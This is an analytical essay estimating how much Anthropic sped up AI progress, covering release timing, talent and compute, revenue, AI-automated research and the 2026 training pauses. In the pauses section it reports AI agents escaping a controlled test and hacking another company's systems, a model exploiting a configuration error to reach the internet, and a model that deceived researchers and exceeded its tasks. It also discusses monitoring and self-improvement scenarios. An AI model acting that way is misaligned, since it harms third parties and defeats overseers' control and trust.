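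Karnofsky called it "a big leap" to infer that an earlier product would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount of time. The commenter agreed, but thought this probably underestimated the acceleration. The commenter reasoned that the effects on investment, hiring and AI research build on one another, so a product that comes three months early should bring transformative AI forward by *at least* three months.

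Karnofsky's last reply gave several reasons to expect less:

- Research would have continued if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back. Most of the work came from labs that were already active, and they had enough money to go at nearly full speed for the few months until GPT-4.
- Like Christiano, he thought GPT-4 would have made its impression anyway. He guessed that investment depends partly on how good visible AI is, in which case ChatGPT's date hardly mattered, and partly on how long people have had to react.
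- Politicians would also have noticed AI later, which partly offsets the harm for anyone who hopes that regulation will slow AI down.

He also could not see how the effect could exceed three months, since other demonstrations would almost inevitably have drawn in the same money and people before transformative AI arrived. That argument is good for a single release but weaker for a lab, which may add to the field's resources every year.

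Karnofsky ended by partly conceding the point. In mid-2022 he had been considerably more negative about careful labs because he worried about this kind of acceleration. By 2023 ChatGPT was already out, and he thought one more lab would probably speed things up much less. He thought the harm had kept falling since then, though he remained ambivalent. The commenter's estimate was mostly about the winter of 2022–23, when, by his account, the harm was probably larger.

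Some evidence suggests that Anthropic hastened ChatGPT's launch. Karen Hao has reported that OpenAI staff heard rumours in 2022 that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told them to launch one within weeks. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, the rumour brought the public's discovery of modern AI forward by 15 weeks. Estimates of how much sooner AGI will arrive because of the launch ranged from Christiano's one week to Habryka's 16 weeks. If there was an even chance that OpenAI would have waited without the rumour, Anthropic's expected contribution is half of that, between a few days and eight weeks.

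The commenter's figure of three to five months is well above this range. The difference would have to come from GPT-4, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT, so by then competition could only speed up its release.

### What others would have supplied

Anthropic could speed up the field most directly by prompting a rival to release a model earlier, but this effect is easy to overestimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, a forum user considered what would happen if OpenAI responded by releasing its next model three months early. OpenAI would need a model better than Claude 3, so it could hardly cut training short and would have to take the three months from safety testing or product development. Customers would get the model sooner, but OpenAI's researchers would have it on the same day either way, and the next training run would start no earlier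 unless the extra revenue paid for chips. Other companies could also have put pressure on OpenAI. Even without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had a large competitor from March 2023, when Google released its own chatbot. OpenAI had no public competitor of that kind in the autumn of 2022, so Anthropic is most likely to have made a difference then.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research that advances capabilities, but its methods can still leak to other labs when employees talk or change jobs. Competitors can also learn from a product what is possible, even if it reveals nothing about how it works. The forum user thought that OpenAI already knew whatever was in Claude 3, and put the worst case at three months. Leaks from Anthropic about reasoning models made almost no difference, because OpenAI and DeepSeek made the approach widely known. Another forum writer, who is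 critical of Anthropic's strategy, knew of little that had leaked from it about these models before then.

Talent is harder to replace. Anthropic's founders included leading members of the GPT-3 team, who would probably have continued similar work at OpenAI if they had stayed. If so, founding Anthropic moved them between labs without increasing the number of people working on capabilities. Their departure may even have slowed OpenAI for a while, and two labs that keep secrets from each other repeat some of each other's experiments. Anthropic did add people who joined because of its attitude to safety and would not have worked on capabilities anywhere else. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, calls it a real concern that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the AI safety community's talent. He decided to join anyway, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy,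 going to Anthropic*, to help design Claude's character. People in jobs like his add less to capabilities than engineers do, though better behavior also makes a model easier to sell.

Anthropic's first large investors included wealthy people worried about AI risk, some of whom might not have funded any other lab. Amazon and Google invested later and would have spent heavily on AI anyway. When chips are scarce, even money that would not otherwise have gone to AI mostly buys chips that someone else wanted.

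Investors can also see from Anthropic's success that a newcomer can catch up with OpenAI, which may encourage them to back more newcomers. Anthropic's commercial record cannot have inspired Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral or DeepSeek, because all three started in 2023, when Anthropic's revenue for the whole year was only $41 million. Its fundraising might have inspired them, but ChatGPT was far more visible proof that language models could make money. The effect could be larger on companies founded since 2025, because Anthropic's valuation has now overtaken OpenAI's, within about five years of Anthropic's founding.

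### If the worried people left

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and has a large financial stake in its success through his job and his wife's shares. In July of that year, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down" if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He argued that plenty of companies want to win and don't share these worries, and that they would take all the investment and much of the talent. In his view, progress would slow mainly because the field would lose people who work on capabilities only out of concern for safety. If Anthropic alone pulled out, he thought its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He said he would like AI to move more slowly, other things being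 equal, but that a departure of this kind would do more harm than good.

Anthropic's critics doubt that another company is always ready to take a lab's place. Their best evidence is the reluctance of Google, Meta and Chinese investors to commit to large language models before ChatGPT. Replacing a lab takes executives who believe in the project, and in 2021 there were very few. The critics say Anthropic's founders removed the obstacles to scaling up language models while at OpenAI, then started a second company to compete with it. They also think a careful lab weakens the opposition to fast development. Such a lab needs investors and ambitious recruits, so it can't argue too strongly for slowing everyone down, and it employs people who might otherwise have campaigned for regulation. The critics are wary of any argument that others would have done the same thing anyway, because it leaves out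 effects that are hard to calculate, such as an additional competitor prompting others to invest.

Both sides could be right, because they are mostly talking about different years. In 2021 only OpenAI was scaling up language models with full conviction. By 2025 several very large companies had committed to building AGI, and they could have used almost any chip or engineer that Anthropic gave up. The critical forum writer quoted on leaks thinks that the founders' earlier work and the founding of Anthropic probably shortened timelines significantly, but that the company now shortens them only a little.

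Karnofsky's stake is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not make him wrong. Carlsmith, who also works for Anthropic, accepts that the company plays a marginal part in accelerating AI and worsening the race, and says he is less sure than he would like to be that it does more good than harm. Neither estimates the speedup in months.

### Claude in 2022 and the products that followed

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began releasing Claude once publicly available models had narrowed the gap. If it had released a chatbot in the summer of 2022, the excitement that ChatGPT later set off might have started several months earlier.

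Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private is good evidence that it once gave up a chance to speed up the field, but not that it slowed the field, since Claude wouldn't have existed without Anthropic. If rumours about Claude did prompt OpenAI to release ChatGPT, Anthropic sped up the field even while keeping Claude private. The episode also makes it harder to say when ChatGPT would have appeared without Anthropic. Claude's developers had a working assistant by mid-2022, and they might have built one just as soon if they had stayed at OpenAI. In that case, Anthropic only moved that work from one lab to another.

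The restraint did not last long. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it would spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In October 2024 it became the first large lab to release a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. Karnofsky's condition for a small effect, that the careful lab should release nothing more advanced than its competitors have, was therefore becoming harder to meet. (Critics concede that none of its early releases was a major advance.)

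Anthropic has been most influential in programming tools. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, a program that lets Claude read, write and run software on a user's own machine. OpenAI released a similar program, Codex CLI, seven weeks later, and Google released Gemini CLI four months after Claude Code. These dates are weak evidence of how much Anthropic sped up the underlying coding ability, even though the releases look like responses to Claude Code. Such a program is quick to build around a model that is already good at coding. OpenAI had been selling such models since 2021, and seven weeks would be far too short to train a new one from scratch. Claude Code probably brought forward the rival products by a few months at most.

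Anthropic may have had a longer-lasting effect on what other labs choose to work on. If its strong sales persuaded OpenAI and Google to move researchers to coding from areas such as video generation, models' coding ability improved faster while the total amount of research stayed the same. This is also displaced activity, but it could bring a threshold forward if reaching that threshold depends on coding ability.

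### Revenue

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026. The figures below are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39bn | $2.98bn |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | $8.06bn |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.14bn |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $0.69bn |

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses using Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects it to pick up again.

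Some of this revenue is surely new to the industry. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months, and they can't all have been paying OpenAI the same amount before. But without Anthropic, many of them would have bought a rival's coding tool, perhaps a slightly worse one a little later. Financial Express reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few purchasing decisions could move billions of dollars from one lab to another. Separating new spending from displaced spending would require evidence of what these customers would have bought instead, which the revenue figures don't provide.

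Investors have so far funded less of Anthropic's spending than the headlines suggest. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and used up only about $10 billion of it. In 2026 its customers have paid for nearly all of its chips. The remaining $131 billion matters mainly because it makes suppliers willing to sign very large contracts.

The share sale could raise up to $100 billion more, and Anthropic began presenting it to investors on 19 November (Willison, 2026). Several competitors are raising money at the same time. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta wants up to $95 billion from new shares and that SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year. Investors will probably fund some of their Anthropic purchases by investing less in its competitors,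 so purchases by investors with no previous stake in AI would be better evidence of added capital.

### Computing capacity

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computation and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia alone sold data centres chips and equipment worth about ten times what Anthropic spent in those six months. Anthropic's share of the world's AI computation is therefore still modest, though its share of what the leading labs use must be much larger.

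Anthropic's commitments for later years are far larger. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlights $441 billion of them, while Mowshowitz puts the total for computation at roughly $800 billion. The two figures presumably count different contracts. Even the lower one is about 25 times what Anthropic was spending per year in early 2026.

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists three large agreements. Amazon is to provide up to five gigawatts of new capacity, and Google and the chip designer Broadcom are to provide another five, using Google's own AI chips. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The third agreement lets Anthropic use SpaceX's data centres Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

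The SpaceX deal is the clearest case of displacement. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, so Anthropic is renting chips from a direct rival. SpaceX's prospectus lists the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Colossus 1 was running before the deal, so the lease added no chips to it. The lease could still speed up the most advanced AI if Anthropic uses the chips better than xAI would have, or if some of them were idle. SpaceX can also spend the $15 billion a year on newer chips, if manufacturers can supply them.

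Amazon and Google are in a similar position, since both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it. While a Google chip is running Claude, it is unavailable for training Google's Gemini models. But the two five-gigawatt agreements are mostly for capacity that doesn't exist yet, which gives suppliers time to expand. If Anthropic's promise to pay led Amazon or Google to order more than they otherwise would have, these contracts are the best evidence that Anthropic adds to the world's supply of computing power, but they add nothing if the two companies would have built the same capacity anyway and rented it to OpenAI.

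### How much depends on replacement

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic has a fifth of the people and chips in frontier AI research, and that the total doubles every year. Without Anthropic, other labs would take on some of those people and chips. The field would lack the rest, so it would reach each level of research input later than it does now.

| Share that other labs take up | Shortfall for the field | Delay |
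|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1.5 weeks |
| 75% | 5% | 4 weeks |
| 50% | 10% | 8 weeks |
| 25% | 15% | 12 weeks |
| None | 20% | 17 weeks |

Karnofsky's "slight slowing down" fits the first two rows. The commenter's three to five months fits only the bottom row, which assumes no replacement and an Anthropic of roughly its present size. In 2023 Anthropic was planning to spend $1 billion over 18 months. That equals about one week of the $50 billion a year that one participant in the ChatGPT dispute thought the major companies were spending on AI. Anthropic's share of frontier research alone would have been higher, but an effect of several months in 2023 must have come almost entirely from the timing of releases.

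It seems most likely that, without Anthropic, other labs would have replaced between half and nine-tenths of its contribution in 2026, leaving the field between one and a half and eight weeks behind. Other labs would gladly have used Anthropic's near-term chips, which supports the nine-tenths figure. Some of its staff would not work elsewhere, which supports the figure of half, and the contracts for later years may support it too. The gain from Anthropic's presence lasts as long as it keeps adding the same proportion to the field, whereas the gain from a single early release fades. The gain would be smaller if investors would by now have built up another lab in Anthropic's place.

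## AI systems doing AI research: whether a lead can now compound

Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models to help build the next ones, which could make a head start last longer than in the earlier cases. Labs that built similar models after GPT-3 had a published paper to learn from and cheaper chips. If a lab keeps a model private, rivals can't study it, but the lab can use it to build a better one.

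Suppose one lab gets such a model in January and its research goes 50 per cent faster. A rival gets an equally good model in July. By then the first lab has done nine months' worth of research at the old pace instead of six, so it is further ahead in capability than it would have been without the model. But the rival now works 50 per cent faster too and can do the same research in six months, so the first lab's lead is still six months.

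As in the feedback model, the gain stays the same number of months if better AI supplies all the growth in research input. It shrinks if chips and staff also grow independently of AI progress, and lengthens mainly if the early model brings in extra money or chips. People who expect a lead to "compound" often mean that the gap in capability will widen. That gap matters too, since six months could one day separate a useful assistant from a system that does the work of a whole lab.

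One helpful model is also not enough to keep the process going. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when gains continue across a sequence of systems, each helping to build a successor that can make the next improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources.

### What the labs measure

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which rates research tasks on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

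Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic's model therefore graded its own contribution, using records the company supplied. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

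Even an accurate index would not measure speed, because a task that Claude leads might take as long as it did before, or might be one that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress as a dramatic acceleration. In its report on Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public, it estimated that a doubling would require productivity gains about ten times as large as those it was seeing.

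OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. In May, they were still working fewer hours in total than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

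The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required human intervention at least once. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

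Both sets of figures come from companies that sell the models. The figures are hard to check because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public tests measure what a model can do, not how much faster a lab works with it.

### Why research speeds up less than labour

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines of code a day to its software as in 2024. Human review of that code then became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slower parts of a process limit how much the whole gains from speeding up one part. Suppose a ten-day project includes four days of coding. If AI does the coding eight times as fast, the project takes six and a half days, so it goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if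 the coding took no time, the project would go just under 1.7 times as fast.

The most striking claim about productivity came from the Mythos Preview report, in which Anthropic's technical staff put their own gain at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company did not explain what the number meant. It could mean any of these:

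- Staff without AI would have to work at four times their normal speed, in everything from coding to meetings, to be as productive.
- The company would need four times as many staff.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI did three-quarters of the work.

The first claim is the strongest. Hiring four times as many people helps less than having everyone work four times as fast, because members of a larger team have to divide up the work and wait for one another's results. Last week's work may also include tasks that people took on only because AI made them easy.

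Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that if staff work L times as fast and have C times as much computation for experiments, research goes about L^0.55 × C^0.45 times as fast. With the same chips, C is 1, so staff who work four times as fast make research only about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood also estimates that better methods account for roughly two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. Faster research speeds up only the improvement in methods, so overall progress is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast.

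| Speed of staff | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| 4 times | 2.15 times | 1.75 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |

The first row is Redwood Research's low-confidence guess at the real effect of AI on Anthropic's staff. Reasonable people could choose other exponents. With an exponent of 0.3 on labour, a fourfold gain speeds up AI progress by a third, and with 0.7, progress slightly more than doubles. The last row also conflicts with Anthropic's estimate that doubling the speed of AI progress would need ten times the gain it saw. If that gain was fourfold, staff would have to work 40 times as fast, which Redwood Research finds very hard to believe. It seems more likely that "fourfold" in the survey meant something much weaker than staff working at four times their normal speed.

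The same caution applies to OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days, because they are extra hours of parallel work and many of them end with a person correcting the result.

The exponent on computation matters because most research at these labs is experimental. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to the final training of its models and nearly all the rest to experiments. An agent can propose a hundred variations on a training method overnight, but the lab needs chips to test them and to run the agent itself. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. By August its researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but they also had many more chips than a year earlier, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

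### How strong the loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, tries to measure whether AI can keep accelerating without more staff or chips from outside. In its model, more capable AI adds to research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, which in turn makes AI more capable. Each of the three links in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a one per cent change in the cause. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. If it is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and if it is below 1, the process dies down unless outside inputs keep growing. The feedback model has the same condition, but the quantities here are easier to measure.

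The economists estimate two of the links from existing data:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. One per cent more effort has therefore gone with one per cent more efficiency, an elasticity of 1.
2. A one per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A whole point therefore takes algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient.

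For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must offset that 15 per cent by making research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

There is almost no direct evidence for this third link, so the paper uses the fourfold claim. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, particularly since they think the fourfold figure is too high.

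The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. The paper also lists a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. That would roughly double the first elasticity and lower the requirement to about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough. But the 9 per cent figure comes from treating a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. After Redwood Research's correction for computation, the claimed fourfold gain yields about 5 per cent a point, and Redwood's own guess of a 1.55-fold gain yields only 1.5 per cent. With either figure, the loop falls short of even the lower requirement.

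An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added 19 per cent. The economists think the third link is getting stronger. In Anthropic's comparisons of how well humans and models choose the next step in a research project, Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. The hundredfold rise in OpenAI's use of coding models also suggests a stronger link, though it measures how much the lab used the models rather than how much it gained from them.

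A stronger loop could still slow down after a burst of progress. For example, if programs already run at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double their speed, and then that source of progress is gone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that can pick apples only from the low branches. More robots clear those branches sooner but still can't reach the higher ones. Agents may also get better at narrow research tasks that a program can check, without matching a good researcher's sense of which problems are worth attempting.

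Sceptics add that the record of AI capabilities shows no clear sign of the loop. Progress on the Epoch index sped up in 2024, at least a year before coding agents were good enough to help researchers much, so AI-assisted research can't have caused the change. In a forum debate, one sceptic attributed the faster progress to labs scaling up methods such as reinforcement learning, which they could do only once from such a low starting point. This is a good argument against treating the faster trend as evidence of the loop, but it is weaker evidence about what agents have done since the spring of 2026, because a lab that gets a better research tool in June may not finish training the resulting model until the following year.

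Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### If AI could do all of the research

The strongest case for a runaway lead concerns systems that don't exist yet. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI that handles the whole research process, from choosing questions to testing new systems. A lab could run many copies of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers produce the biggest innovations today. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes his scenario in which a lab replaces them with thousands or millions of AIs that do research equally well.

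If this happened, today's figures would be a poor guide. A lab that automates 90 per cent of a project still waits for people to do the last tenth, but at 100 per cent that wait disappears. The third link in the economists' loop could therefore strengthen suddenly. The trend in models' abilities is another reason to take the scenario seriously. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the length of tasks models complete half the time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent.

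A million researchers would still have to share the lab's chips, both to think and to run experiments. The scenario depends on them finding ways to learn more from fewer or smaller experiments, and nobody has shown how far that can go. (With Redwood Research's exponents, labour could in principle make up for any shortage of chips, but it trusts its formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.)

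The time each round takes matters just as much for a single lab. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that economic models have neglected this "generation time", and that truly explosive growth is harder to achieve than they suggest. If a lab is six months ahead and needs six months to build and train a successor, it completes one round before its rival matches its current model. If it needs three weeks, it completes eight or nine. The lead is six months in both cases, but in the second the gap in capability might be too large for the rival to still matter.

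Several labs may also automate AI research at about the same time. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of *each* leading American lab will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a few years. That would speed up the whole field, and the first lab to automate would have advanced progress only by the number of months it was ahead of the others.

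### Keeping the gain inside one lab

A lab can use a model internally for as long as it likes before releasing it. Redwood Research thought Mythos Preview was much better than anything the public could use, so for a time Anthropic's researchers had a tool that their rivals lacked. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. The median researcher there spent a steady $150 or so a day on agents in early July, then about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the rise began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

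How much a private model adds to the lead depends on how much better it is than whatever the rival's researchers already use. Suppose the leading lab's staff work 1.55 times as fast with AI, and the rival's staff work 1.4 times as fast with an older model. By Redwood Research's formula, the leader's overall progress is only about 4 per cent faster than it would be with the rival's tools, so six months of exclusive use gains it about one week of progress.

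Secrecy prevents some kinds of copying altogether, since outsiders can't distil a model whose answers they never see. An engineer who changes jobs can explain a training method to a new employer but can't take the finished model, so the rival still has to use time and chips to train its own. But rivals can also reach the same capabilities independently, and they matched o1 within months.

A private model earns nothing from customers, however. Coding agents have been a major source of Anthropic's revenue and, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, have also driven the acceleration of AI research. Selling them pays for chips, which could lengthen the lead, but it also lets others use them. If a model speeds up research by 27 per cent and its owner does a fifth of the field's research, private use speeds up the field by about 5 per cent, while a release that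 reached every lab would speed it up by as much as 27 per cent. A lab may therefore keep a longer lead by not releasing its model, even if a release would do more to speed up the field.

Growth in rivals' computing power shrinks the lead in either case. The economists cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If each lab's supply grows at that rate, a rival six months behind has 1.8 times as many chips for each step as the leader had at that step. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.45, the rival's research then goes about 1.3 times as fast, so it takes a little under five months to do the research that took the leader six.

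As in the feedback model, only growth in outside inputs causes this erosion. If chips and staff together keep tripling every year and λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.5, a six-month gain falls to about two months after two years. If they instead double every two years, it falls to a little over four months. A shortage of chips or electricity would therefore slow AI research as a whole but make an early lead last longer.

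## The pauses of 2026: whether a slowdown at one lab lasts

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each deliberately held back some of their work. If other forces pull progress back to trend after one lab speeds it up, they should do the same after one lab slows it down. The persistence fraction also applies to slowdowns. If a lab loses six weeks and the date of a later threshold slips by three, the fraction is 0.5.

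### What stopped and what carried on

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models OpenAI meant to release next. On 7 August, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and paused much of the work on it. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) suggests that no leading lab had slowed one of its models for this reason before.

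The table shows the main interruptions. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training.

| When | Lab | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for upcoming models, for two weeks | Other research, customer products |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Product releases |
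| October | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller experiments, product releases |

Anthropic's position changed over the same months. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

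OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, though some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra in early September. Then a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI still released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

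OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. If OpenAI had always intended to release GPT-6.2 in mid-November, the delay has washed out. If it built GPT-6.2 to replace the cancelled model and pushed back whatever came next, the delay remains.

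Anthropic's delay is the longest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, and Google released Gemini Neon that same month. These releases don't show that a rival took advantage of a pause, because a model released during an 11-day pause must have been in training well before it.

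### Staff, chips and the costs that continue

A short pause leaves little room for replacement, because the staff keep their jobs and the lab keeps its chips. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. Safety and alignment work was the first to move into the company's new, more secure research environments, and teams of AI agents spent part of the September pause trying to break out of them. OpenAI's August statement gives no figure for idle chips.

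At Anthropic, dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, though by no means all. He also says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

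These changes could slow the labs more than the pauses did, because they continue after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation of whatever it monitors. If half of a lab's research computation needs this monitoring, the lab can do about 9 per cent less research computation on the same chips. By Redwood Research's formula, that slows its research by about 4 per cent, or two weeks over a year, which is as long as the August pause. If a lab instead moves a tenth of its capabilities researchers to safety, its research slows by about 6 per cent by the same formula, or three weeks a year. The labs may recover some of this time, since agents that stay within their instructions need less correction.

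Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. In the earlier example, a lab with a better private model progressed only about 4 per cent faster than it would have with its rival's tools. At that rate, the wait would delay Anthropic's progress by about half a day per model. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cause a delay of two to four days. A wait would matter far more if a new model could do research that the previous one couldn't do at all.

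The supply of chips kept growing during the pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* announces both the slowdown and the company's part in a data-centre project of about eight gigawatts in Ohio.

### Two weeks on a capability index

A two-week delay is too small to find in data like the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rises by about 15 points a year, so two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points, and 11 days is less than half a point. Epoch AI's score for o1 changed by 0.4 points from one edition of its tables to another, and neighbouring versions of Claude can differ by a whole point.

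Anthropic's six weeks would amount to about 1.7 points of progress, enough to notice in principle. But the affected model won't start pretraining until January, and once it comes out, we will need to know when it would have come out otherwise. Release dates are also irregular. Nearly 11 weeks passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about three points of progress at the usual rate. An ordinary decision to release a model a fortnight later therefore looks the same as a pause. The frontier score is also the best score from any lab, so a delay at OpenAI doesn't change it while Anthropic has the best model.

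*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post still accepts that the schedule moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause caused almost no initial delay, and there is no slowdown that could last.

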